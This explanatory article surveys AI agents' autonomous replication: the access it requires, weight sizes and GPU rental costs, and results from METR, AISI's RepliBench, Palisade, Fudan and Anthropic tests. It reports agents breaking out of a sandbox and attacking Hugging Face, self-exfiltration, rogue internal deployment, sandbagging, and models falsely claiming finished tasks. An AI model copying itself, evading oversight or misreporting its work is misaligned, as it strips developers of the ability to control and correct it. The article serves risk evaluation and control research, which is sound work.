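# Resource acquisition by AI agents: the access autonomous replication requires and the controls that limit it

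## What is autonomous replication, and what must an agent have to do it?

Autonomous replication means that an AI agent sets up working copies of itself and keeps them running without human help. An agent here is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take actions over many steps as well as answer questions. Evaluators have tested for this ability since 2023, mainly because copies spread over other people's machines would have no common off switch, whereas a developer can switch off software that runs on its own machines. The harm would depend on the agent, and *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a range from a minor annoyance, such as a malignant spam bot, to costly cyberattacks.

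### The parts of an agent

The model is the part of an agent that produces text. Training produces the model's weights, a long list of numbers stored in a file, and anyone who has that file can run the model. Inference means running a model, and compute means the processors, memory and running time this takes. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text.

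A model by itself can only write text. Ordinary software called a harness, or scaffolding, turns that text into actions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) described a cycle that most agents still follow. The harness sends the model a prompt containing a goal and a list of the kinds of action available. The model writes some reasoning, if the harness allows it, and then names an action. The harness carries out the action on a computer and adds the action and its result to the prompt. It then sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or the agent gets stuck.

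The actions available to an agent are called its tools. The most important tool for autonomous replication is the shell, or terminal, a text interface through which a user or an agent runs commands on a computer. The explainer *AI escaped its sandbox what does that actually mean* points out that an agent with a shell can use every program already on the machine, install others from the internet, and write and run new ones.

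These parts usually sit on different computers. A comment under *But have the weights left the server*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists three: an inference server that holds the weights and runs the model, a scaffold server that runs the harness, and an execution server that runs the agent's commands. An agent can therefore fully control the execution server and still have no route to its own weights.

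A second process (a running program) on the same machine is not a replica. An agent with a shell can easily start another instance of its harness, but the new instance sends its requests to the same inference server, and the owner who could turn off the original can turn off both. Some harnesses routinely do this to hand part of a job to a "subagent" that begins with a fresh prompt. Under the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an agent self-replicates when it deploys a complete, working replica, with weights, application code and runtime environment, "onto other machines or clusters without human supervision". In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study from the research group Palisade, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) say that the weights, the harness and the prompt must all be copied. The prompt is tiny and easy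 to overlook, but without it the model on the new machine would have no task.

Self-exfiltration, a narrower term, means that a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can replicate without self-exfiltrating, because the weights are already public. A model that has copied its weights to an outside disk has exfiltrated itself, but it has not replicated until someone or something runs them.

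Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have no access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues had agents built on them install the weights of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. This is a fair test of whether an agent can get a working model and harness onto a new machine. But the result was a Qwen agent rather than a copy of the original, so it is self-replication only in a loose sense.

### METR's 2023 report

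Much of the present vocabulary goes back to the report by Kinniment and colleagues, who worked at METR, a non-profit evaluator that had until then gone by the name ARC Evals. They were looking for a dangerous capability to measure in realistic conditions, at a time when most benchmarks consisted of multiple-choice questions or short programming problems. They settled on what they called "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, and defined it by four abilities that a system must have together:

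- making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- using money or other resources to obtain more computing power;
- installing its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improving itself;
- recognising when a strategy is failing and changing to another.

The team deliberately left escape from the developer off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still help them assess the risk if a model's weights had already leaked or been stolen, since the difficulty of getting the weights out would then offer no protection.

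They then built four agents. Three ran on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4: one with a minimal harness that could run shell commands, one with a more elaborate harness that could delegate to subagents and browse the web, and one that used the elaborate harness with a pre-release version of the model. The fourth ran on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Each agent attempted twelve tasks, and a human graded each of the 48 runs as complete, partially complete or not complete.

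Some of the tasks were simple lookups of a password in a filesystem, the BBC's most-read headlines, or a vote count on Wikipedia. Others asked an agent to count the dogs in a picture, find a company's new employees and their email addresses, set up a Bitcoin wallet, or place a phone call through an online service. Three tasks were closer to replication itself. They required installing GPT-J, an early open-weight model, on a rented server, writing a new language-model agent, and writing a script to restart the agent whenever its machine restarted. The team thought two tasks were nearly as hard as ARA itself: carrying out a phishing attack on a consenting student and retraining a small open-weight model to handle longer texts.

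The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, then failed when something unexpected came up. One GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions in its phishing attempt, but near the beginning it had mistakenly researched a different person with the same name as the student. The team had picked tasks they believed were easier than replicating in the wild, so they concluded that these agents were far from capable of it.

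That inference from failure seems sound, but success would have shown much less. The team supplied account credentials for most of the tasks because agents at the time often could not open accounts with online services, and no agent had to do the tasks one after another as a real replicator would. Kinniment and colleagues also wrote that their tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, and that fine-tuning or a better harness could produce much stronger agents from existing models. Their caution was justified, as later agents completed many of the separate steps and, by 2026, the whole sequence on machines that researchers had prepared.

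### Four kinds of access

METR's definition lists abilities, but a list of what an agent must have access to is often more useful for limiting it, because an owner or provider can withhold access.

| Access | What it supplies | What an agent lacks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | A way to run commands on a computer: moving files, installing software, starting programs | Any means of acting on the machine. The model can describe a copy but cannot set one up |
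| Hardware | Another machine, with processors and memory sufficient for the model | A place for the copy to run. The weights stay an inert file |
| Weights | The model itself, whether from the developer's servers or from a public download | Anything for the new harness to run, unless it can go on using inference on somebody else's servers |
| Continuing compute | The money, credentials or unnoticed presence that keeps the hardware available | Time. The copy stops when a bill goes unpaid or the owner reclaims the machine |

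AISI divides the problem slightly differently, into obtaining weights, replicating onto compute, obtaining resources, and persistence, which means keeping the new compute and staying out of human control for extended periods. It derived this list by adapting fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backwards from an outcome to everything that must happen first. The list has no separate entry for a shell, and it splits what the table calls continuing compute between resources and persistence. In both the table and AISI's list, an agent needs every item, so denying it any one should prevent replication.

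The word "should" in that sentence is a qualification, because the rows are not independent. One stolen credential for a cloud account can supply a shell, hardware and some weeks of running time, and an intruder who takes over a server with suitable processors gets both a shell and hardware. A defender who counts four barriers may therefore have only two that work independently.

Continuing compute is the easiest requirement to overlook, since a demonstration can stop as soon as the copy answers its first request. The Shanghai researchers included it in one of their tests. To free up resources, an automated process periodically scales down the services the agent has deployed, so the agent has to keep its copy running as well as start it.

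### Ability, inclination and permission

Reports about replication often conflate three questions about an agent: whether it could copy itself (which researchers call capability), whether it would try (propensity), and whether its permissions allow it. The answers can differ for the same agent. For example, an engineer might give a coding agent a cloud account that lets it rent servers. The agent may well be able to set up a copy, and its permissions may not prevent it, but nothing in its work leads it to make one.

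Most published tests measure whether an agent can replicate and deliberately leave out whether it would choose to. When a model refused one of the 2023 tasks, METR's overseers overrode the refusal. Air and colleagues told their agents to replicate and describe their study as a measurement of capability. A high success rate in such a test is no evidence that an agent would replicate unasked. According to Air and colleagues, AISI's evaluations showed self-replication capability rising from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and AISI reported no spontaneous attempts over the same period.

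An agent's ability to replicate and its inclination to do so may be linked. Robert Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that training reinforces models for being very aggressive about solving the problem in front of them, or at least about convincing people that they have solved it, and that this gives them enough reason to take more compute. Air and colleagues similarly argue that an agent does better at long tasks if it keeps running and controls more resources, so training on such tasks may produce a tendency to secure both. If either argument is right, some of the training that makes agents more able to replicate also makes them more inclined to. This is still a prediction, because the recorded replication attempts come from tests that researchers designed to provoke them.

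Permissions depend on the agent's surroundings. A sandbox, for instance, is an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, but the software that enforces the restriction has flaws. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an isolated cybersecurity test had used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet. If an agent has that kind of skill, what it is permitted to do limits it less, and its access depends partly on its capabilities.

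### A person's decision or the agent's own

A person could release a self-copying agent, or the agent could start copying itself on its own initiative. METR's report already mentioned both possibilities, and Air and colleagues treat them as separate threat models.

An agent released by a person needs no inclination of its own to replicate, because the instruction is in the prompt. The person can also choose an open-weight model, which gives the agent access to its weights, and can pay for the first machine. Self-propagating malware is already a routine part of cybercrime, and Air and colleagues think that criminals and state-aligned groups both have reasons to add an AI agent to it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, since anyone who has the weights can retrain it. The remaining limits are the security of the machines the agent would try to enter and the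 supply of hardware.

An agent that replicates on its own initiative faces more barriers than one released deliberately. Nobody has told it to replicate, so the inclination must come from its training or its task. If it runs on a leading closed model, it must also get its weights out of the developer's servers or recreate them, and then find hardware that can run a model of that size. Air and colleagues do not regard these barriers as fixed, because small open-weight models are improving fast and an agent might make do with one, although that model would continue the agent's work without being a copy of it. Their experiments bear most directly on deliberate release. For an agent acting on its own, they provide evidence about ability but not about the other barriers.

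### What has happened and what has not

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four things that the phrase "rogue AI" covers: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut wrote in October 2026 that the first two had already happened, and described the other two as hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, which human criminals do every day, while breaking out means escaping a sandbox. The July 2026 incident involved both. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models left their test environment and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16.

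Many people who read that the models had "escaped" thought the models had copied themselves onto other servers and were running there. *AI escaped its sandbox what does that actually mean* attributes much of the confusion to that reading, which describes something much closer to full escape. Nobody has disclosed that any weights left OpenAI. *But have the weights left the server* concedes that a hidden copy is not very likely, but calls for OpenAI to demonstrate that none exists, and for the same demonstration after every such incident. Several commenters replied that the weights sit on separate, better-guarded servers. That is a good reason to think escape improbable, but it is based on how AI companies normally arrange their machines, and evidence about this case would have to come from OpenAI's records. The Palisade experiments don't count as full escape either, because the weights were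 public and the researchers had set up every machine involved.

The closest counterpart to insider infiltration is what evaluators call a rogue internal deployment, in which an agent runs inside an AI company without the company's authorisation. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) lists this and self-exfiltration as separate pathways to catastrophic harm. The distinction makes sense because an agent that stays inside does not have to move the weights past the company's outer defences or find hardware elsewhere. It needs only to use some of the company's own compute without being noticed.

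METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed that possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation. According to Wiblin's summary, agents at the time could plausibly have started a minimal rogue deployment, but not yet one that could do meaningful damage.

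## What hardware does a running copy need?

A running copy needs a machine with enough fast memory to hold its model's weights. The harness and the prompt fit on almost any computer, but the weights are far bigger. The processor must read through them for each fragment of text it produces, so the machine has to load them into memory, not just store them on a disk. This requirement rules out most computers for most models.

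### Memory

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters (the learned numbers) multiplied by the number of bytes that store each one. Developers often release models at two bytes per parameter. Quantisation, which rounds the numbers, can shrink them to one byte or half a byte each, but it usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

Inference also needs working memory. A model processes text as tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and stores intermediate results for every token in its prompt. Agents use a lot of this memory because their prompts grow with every action.

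Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models in the Palisade experiments, has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each. Air and colleagues ran it on one A100, a data-centre GPU (the kind of processor that runs most large models) with 80 GB of memory. That leaves 26 GB for working space.

Their larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has 122 billion parameters stored at about one byte each, and its weights came to about 119 GB. They fit on two 80 GB cards, with about 40 GB free. The "A10B" in the name means the model uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for any one token. This makes it faster but saves almost no memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

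The largest open-weight models have reached a trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take up 1,000 GB, which requires at least thirteen 80 GB cards and leaves only 40 GB of working space across the whole set. Leading closed models are probably bigger still. Their developers rarely publish sizes, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports a belief that some exceed 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size would need at least 63 matching cards, spread across several servers with fast connections between them.

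### Rent

Air and colleagues quote cloud prices of $1 to $2 an hour for one A100 and $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, a newer card with the same amount of memory. Thirty days is 720 hours. The figures below for the trillion-parameter and 5-trillion-parameter models are extrapolations that multiply the same H100 price ($2.50 to $4 an hour per card) by the minimum number of cards.

| Parameters | Bytes each | Weights | 80 GB cards | Rent per hour | Rent for 30 days |
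|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 2 | 54 GB | 1 A100 | $1–2 | $720–1,440 |
| 122 billion | about 1 | about 119 GB | 2 H100s | $5–8 | $3,600–5,760 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | at least 13 H100s | $32.50–52 | $23,400–37,440 |
| 5 trillion | 1 | 5,000 GB | at least 63 H100s | $157.50–252 | $113,400–181,440 |

A person who wanted to release an agent on the 27-billion-parameter model could easily afford the first machine. An agent without such a backer would have to find the same amount every month, and ten copies on ten A100s would cost $7,200 to $14,400 a month. Money therefore limits the number of copies and the size of the model much more than it limits running a single copy of a small model.

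An agent that breaks into a machine doesn't pay rent for it, but it has to find a suitable one. Few internet-facing servers have GPUs large enough for these models, and Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding one that an agent could reach and break into. This bottleneck would matter much less if a capable model could run on ordinary hardware.

### Consumer hardware

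In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing for AI, put the limit for a consumer graphics card of the RTX 5090 generation at about 40 billion parameters. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model is about three times that limit, a trillion-parameter open-weight model is 25 times the limit, and a closed model of 5 trillion parameters is 125 times the limit.

Air and colleagues use the same limit to argue that their result is within reach of consumer hardware, since two of the models that replicated have 27 and 35 billion parameters. The argument depends on quantisation, because an RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory and 27 billion parameters at two bytes each need 54 GB. At half a byte each, they would need about 13.5 GB and would fit. But the researchers ran both models on A100s, so it is still unknown how often a compressed version would complete the whole task on a consumer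 card.

Much cheaper computers can run much smaller models. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a small single-board computer with 4 GB of memory that was already controlling part of a house. At half a byte per parameter, the weights should take 500 megabytes, but the file was 768 megabytes because compressed models usually keep some parameters at higher precision. The model generated about 13 tokens a second, faster than Saxton could read.

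The model followed instructions less well. Saxton gave it six prompts, and it scored six out of eight points. He listed three devices it was allowed to control and told it to refuse requests for anything else, but it issued a command to switch on an unlisted garage light. No devices were connected. The version with 4 billion parameters might have done better, but it needed an estimated 3.6 GB and the computer had only 3 GB to spare.

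In Saxton's test, the model that fitted on the board made an elementary mistake, and the next size up did not fit. Saxton concludes that compute is "no longer the hard part". That is true for running some model, but the test suggests that compute is still an obstacle to running a competent one. The test took one evening and used one board, but the trade-off between size and competence applies to every cheap device.

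### Anthropic's study of October 2026

Splitting one model across many cheap devices might avoid that trade-off. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines this and other routes to replication on cheap hardware. Zhou and Freeman work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and they published the study on October 12. Its main results come from three separate tests, which are easy to confuse.

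In one test the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each, or $825 in all, and ran the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them. Each box had 4 GB of memory. Even at half a byte per parameter the model would take 13 GB, so no single box could hold it. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second.

At that speed, 1,000 tokens (perhaps 750 words) take about 43 minutes. An agent that wrote 200 tokens for each action would need about 14 hours for a hundred actions, not counting the time to read its prompt. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the study's estimate of a day or more for each copy. The test showed that such hardware can run a mid-sized model. Because the researchers themselves divided the model among the boxes, the test left open whether an agent could arrange this unaided.

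Another test involved setting up a model on unfamiliar machines. Ordinary malware can handle such machines only if its author planned for them. An agent built on a 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, the agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B and installed the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It was therefore setting up a different model, much as the Claude and GPT agents did in the Palisade experiments. The team also let small models leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

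The remaining test combined the steps. The researchers built an isolated network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, and an agent had to spread from one to the others and get a model running on each. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole sequence. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to 量子位.

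This result most resembles replication, but the researchers wrote that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The devices required no login, so the agent did not have to break into them, and Zhou and Freeman therefore call the success rate an upper bound on what would happen in the real world. GLM-5.2 also did not copy itself. It installed an 8-billion-parameter model and directed the process from a separate server because, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains, the imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

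Cheap devices would supply less computing power than their numbers suggest. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control), infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. At fifteen boxes per copy, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model. Stanciuc reports the study's estimate that a network of that size would have roughly the computing power of 40 H100s. At the prices Air and colleagues quote, anyone can rent 40 H100s for $72,000 to $115,000 a month. The advantage of hijacked boxes for a replicator would be that no single provider could cut them all off.

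### The charge of fear-mongering

Critics objected within a day. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the study had not demonstrated self-replication, hacking or agency. As Nolan reports, Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had been explicitly told to spread, and that the researchers had deliberately left the target machines without a login. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still had not shown what the headline claimed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site, raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index. In November, Bordoloi (2026) asked in the headline of *Anthropic’s Self-Replicating AI Warning* whether the warning was "another instance of fear-mongering".

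Kurtzer is right about the hacking and about self-replication in the strict sense, because the model in charge copied a different model. Zhou and Freeman had disclosed both facts, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) mentioned the missing security steps in its summary. The point about instructions is weaker, because the study measured capability and made no claim about propensity.

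The complaint is strongest against the title. "May be capable of self-replicating" suggests that some current model might already manage it, but according to the text, small models are still months away. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was milder than the critics and called the post a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. That seems the better reading, because the results are informative about separate parts of the problem and the warning depends on a forecast.

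### How fast small models are catching up

Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they have to do them in sequence. Based on how quickly small open-weight models have improved, they estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if that rate continues, and that small models that replicate using their own weights may be possible soon after. They call the estimate rough. The devices in the tests also had no login, so a small model that matched GLM-5.2 would have shown only that it can spread among devices without one.

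The Palisade results give a second, cruder measure of the gap. Qwen3.6-27B produced a working replica in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse, the same rate as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released only about two months before the study appeared. Claude Opus 4.6, released a month before GPT-5.4, reached 81%. On this task, the small model matched one frontier developer's model but was far behind another's, so any single figure for the lag is doubtful.

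Progress between releases is also hard to measure from so few runs. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working replica in 25 attempts, and its successor of the same size, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, produced four in 31. If the two models were equally good, all four successes would come from the newer one about 9% of the time by chance. The newer model broke into the target in 81% of runs, up from 36%, which is stronger evidence that it was better. Size was a poor guide to performance, as the 27-billion-parameter model did better than the one with 122 billion.

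For replication, the distance between small models and the frontier matters less than whether a small model is good enough for the task. Models that fit on a consumer graphics card could become good enough even if the best closed models stayed just as far ahead. Repeating the eight-device test with newer small models would show whether Zhou and Freeman's forecast has held. The hardware would still limit a model that passed, because one with around 26 billion parameters would need about fifteen TV boxes per copy and would generate less than one token per second on them.

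## Which of the necessary steps can agents do one at a time?

To replicate onto a machine with enough memory, an agent must gain access to it, install the weights and harness, and keep them running. In April 2025 AISI published the full version of RepliBench, which measures steps like these separately. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 task families, cover the four domains on AISI's list: obtaining resources, obtaining weights, replicating onto compute, and persisting there. AISI tested five leading models of the time. METR's twelve tasks from 2023 had covered some of the same steps less thoroughly.

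### What the tasks ask

In one family of tasks, an agent signs up for an account with Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, and completes simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it tries to copy a set of weights to a different server against defences of varying strength. In a third, it has to write software that coordinates a network of machines according to a fixed specification. The agent attempts each task separately, so it never has to run the weights it copied in one task on the server it rented in another.

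AISI calls the task family closest to actual replication Recursive Replication. The agent must set up copies of itself across a network of machines, each with a set of weights and a script that runs the agent. The test then checks whether a copy can do the same task. This check matters because replication stops if the copies work but cannot make more copies.

### Ten attempts or one

AISI gives its main results as pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten independent attempts in a row, so its pass@10 is about 65%. In general, a success rate of p gives a pass@10 of 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, so a rate of only 7% is enough to exceed 50%, the threshold AISI used in its summary.

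Counting one success in ten attempts as a pass can overstate a model's ability, depending on how many attempts it would really get. The measure is reasonable for early warning of a new ability, and an agent that can retry easily and unnoticed may need only one success. But at many of these steps, a failed attempt can make the next one harder. A provider that rejects a suspicious application may look harder at the next, and a failed attempt to copy weights may alert the people guarding them. The test also has a grader to identify the attempt that worked. An agent outside the test would have to recognise success itself, and AISI saw models report a task as complete when they had taken no action.

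A test from another field illustrates the difference between solving a task once and solving it reliably. In *scBench-Long* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks in cell biology, Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 21 tasks three times each with the Claude Code harness. It solved eight tasks at least once, for a pass@3 score of 38%, but only two all three times. Over all 63 attempts, it succeeded 16 times, or 25%. Models can also rank differently when scored on repeated success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) found that, on short coding problems, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.4 on single attempts but solved more problems five times out of five.

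### Results in spring 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 for the hardest variants. AISI concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at that point, but succeeded at many components and were improving rapidly.

| Domain | What the leading models could do | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|
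| Obtaining resources | Use cloud providers' websites, rent servers of a suitable size, handle cryptocurrency payments, and sometimes persuade simulated people to give them money | Passing an identity check |
| Obtaining weights | Copy weights out of a simple security setup | Getting past more realistic defences |
| Replicating onto compute, and persisting there | Write programs that spread themselves | Setting up an agent from scratch so that it runs robustly and keeps its access |

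The models did best on tasks with a well-defined interface, such as a provider's sign-up page. They failed the identity check completely, although it was simple. AISI expected scores on that check to rise substantially with the next models because image generation had improved since the tests.

Agents had trouble with durable deployments because of weaknesses in their own engineering. Those weaknesses were unlikely to last, because agents have become much better engineers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that in late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%.

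### The rise from 5% to 60%

The same report tracks replication scores over a longer period. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI does not name the models. It judged that models were still unlikely to replicate under real conditions.

AISI calculated these percentages by running each task ten times per model and averaging the success rates, so a task that worked in three of the ten runs scored 0.3. Pass@10 would count that task as a pass because at least one run succeeded. An average of 60% is therefore much harder to reach than a pass@10 of 60%. These averages also cover only 11 of the 20 families, so they can't be compared directly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 out of 20.

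An average over so few families is also imprecise. If success rates varied across families with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the standard error of the average would be about 12 points. That is too small to cast doubt on a rise of more than 50 points, but it would mean that a narrow lead doesn't show one model is better than another.

The average also doesn't show which tasks the models failed. A model could reach 60% by succeeding six times in ten at every task family, or by doing six or seven families almost perfectly and always failing the rest. The second model might be unable to replicate at all if the families it failed were necessary. AISI's breakdown for the third quarter of 2025 shows the same unevenness as in the spring. The five top models did best at obtaining compute and money, and worse at replicating onto the compute and keeping access to it.

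Public RepliBench scores are out of date. In spring 2026 TakeOverBench, a website that tracks tests of dangerous abilities, still listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the top scorer and had not been updated for thirteen months. Newer evidence on single steps comes from studies that use other tasks. In Zhou and Freeman's study, the small model set up inference on unfamiliar hardware. That is part of replicating onto compute, one of the domains in which the best models of 2025 were weakest, but it falls short of a durable deployment.

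Open-weight models have probably caught up with the 2025 results too. AISI put their general lag behind closed models at four to eight months. If the lag on replication tasks is similar, open-weight models reached the level of summer 2025 by about spring 2026. Without new tests, we can't assume that the weak points of 2025 are still barriers.

### When failure counts against replication

AISI draws only a limited inference from the benchmark, that "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". Developers can use a model's failure on these tasks in an inability-based safety case, an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. The inference holds only if the failed task is necessary for replication and the model failed because it lacked the ability.

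The first assumption is weaker than it looks. AISI derived its components by adapting the fault tree, which normally has "and" junctions, where every branch must succeed, and "or" junctions, where any one branch is enough. AISI treats all four of its domains as required, so they form an "and" junction. But there are several ways to obtain resources, and a model that fails an identity check loses only the ways that include one. AISI concluded from the failures that models would have trouble using the traditional financial system "without human enablers", which implies that a human accomplice could remove the obstacle.

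An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't need to steal weights, one that breaks into servers doesn't need to pay for them, and a rogue deployment inside an AI company might not need to do either. All of these agents would still have to get a copy running and keep it running. The poor results on replication and persistence were therefore better evidence that agents can't replicate autonomously than the failed identity checks were, even though agents failed the identity checks more clearly. A safety case based on identity checks would cover only agents that have to rent machines from a provider that performs those checks.

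The second assumption fails if a model can do a task but doesn't. Some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. Some stopped early or handed in incomplete work despite instructions not to. AISI warns that such behaviour can confound the measurement. A refusal may also disappear under a different prompt or after retraining.

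Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would be worse, because a model might conceal an ability from its testers. AISI found that some models can sandbag when prompted to. It also ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose, though a few models noticed the test and acted differently. AISI acknowledges the monitor could have missed subtler cases. It also says its tests may underestimate what models can do, since it often can't fine-tune them and doesn't always build a special harness for a task.

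### Why passing everything proves less

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score on every component would not show that a model can replicate. It would only remove one reason for thinking the model cannot.

An agent's success rates on separate steps are a poor guide to whether it can complete all of them. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time at each of four independent steps. With one attempt at each, it completes all four 13% of the time (0.6⁴). With ten attempts at each, it completes them more than 99.9% of the time. The outcome therefore depends on whether the agent can notice a failed step and try again without being caught, which RepliBench does not measure for the sequence as a whole.

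In practice, the steps are not independent either. An agent that is good at one step will often be good at the next, which makes completing the whole sequence more likely than the product of the individual success rates. But a mistake in one step can also carry over to the next. An agent that rents a server too small for its weights may complete the rental task but make the next one impossible. In experiments by Air and colleagues, for example, one model usually broke into its target but rarely produced a working replica.

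AISI adds that a real replicator would have to complete its steps without being detected. An action that succeeds when tested as a single task could still expose the agent.

### The cost of simulation

AISI simulated outside services where it could, including cloud providers and payment processors. This lets evaluators test a model without opening fraudulent accounts or taking money from strangers. But a simulated provider has no fraud team and doesn't change its sign-up process during the study, and a simulated person who hands over money loses nothing. Success in simulation therefore probably overstates what an agent could do in the real world. Failure is more informative, unless the model fails because it has noticed the simulation. A model that honestly tries and cannot pass a simple imitation of an identity check is unlikely to pass a stricter real one.

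More realistic tests carry their own risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made after agents with internet access went beyond their task and acted against real people during a test of hacking skills. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming most of its work at the end of September 2026, it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed their design. Evaluators who have seen this happen will have good reason to keep simulating services, so the gap between tests and real-world conditions may not close.

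Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that responsible researchers may never be able to close this gap for the most dangerous abilities. They rated 19 studies on whether each measured what it claimed to measure, covered the full range of the ability, and would generalise to real use. RepliBench got the top mark, "reasonable", on the first criterion and "proceed with caution" on the other two. None of the 19 got the top mark for generalising to real use.

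Uuk and colleagues graded the overall evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", the lowest grade on their scale. The grade is less informative than it sounds, because they had only two studies and their rules assign it whenever there is a weak result for an ability and a weak result against it. The result against came from RepliBench, on which AISI found that the models of spring 2025 fell short. Pan and colleagues (2025) used fewer but more integrated scenarios and reported success. Uuk and colleagues call the two studies complementary, and both could be right about what they tested. The review also covers only models released up to mid-2025, so it cannot show whether later models have overcome the failures that counted against replication.

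## How far do agents get when the steps are joined?

RepliBench scored the steps of replication separately. Other researchers have told agents to complete most or all of the steps in a single run, with success rates from 0% to 90%. Much of that variation comes from whether the researchers initially supplied a machine with the right processors, permission to use it, or scripts that start the model. An agent given all three mostly has to copy files and fix errors.

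### Copying with access already granted

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers, at Fudan University, told each agent to replicate itself on the machine it was already using, which had eight A100 GPUs, and then did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a copy of the model and the agent program ended up running independently of the originals. The Qwen agent succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama agent in five.

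The copy ran its own model, so it would have survived if someone had stopped the original program, but not if someone had switched off the computer. Pan and colleagues report that replication also worked between two machines in an initial experiment, but they moved to a single isolated machine for safety and measured their success rates there.

No agent refused. In three of its trials, the Llama agent never formed a workable plan, and one of its mistakes was overlooking that the copy needed its own running model. In another failed trial, an agent suspected that its own model server was interfering with the new one and shut it down, which ended the run.

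A few months later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They moved the copy into a second container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer. The agent had to log in to a service that allocated the container, transfer its files, install missing software, start the model and start the agent program. Each model got ten trials, with a limit of two hours for models above 30 billion parameters and 40 minutes for smaller ones. Agents built on 11 of the 32 models succeeded at least once.

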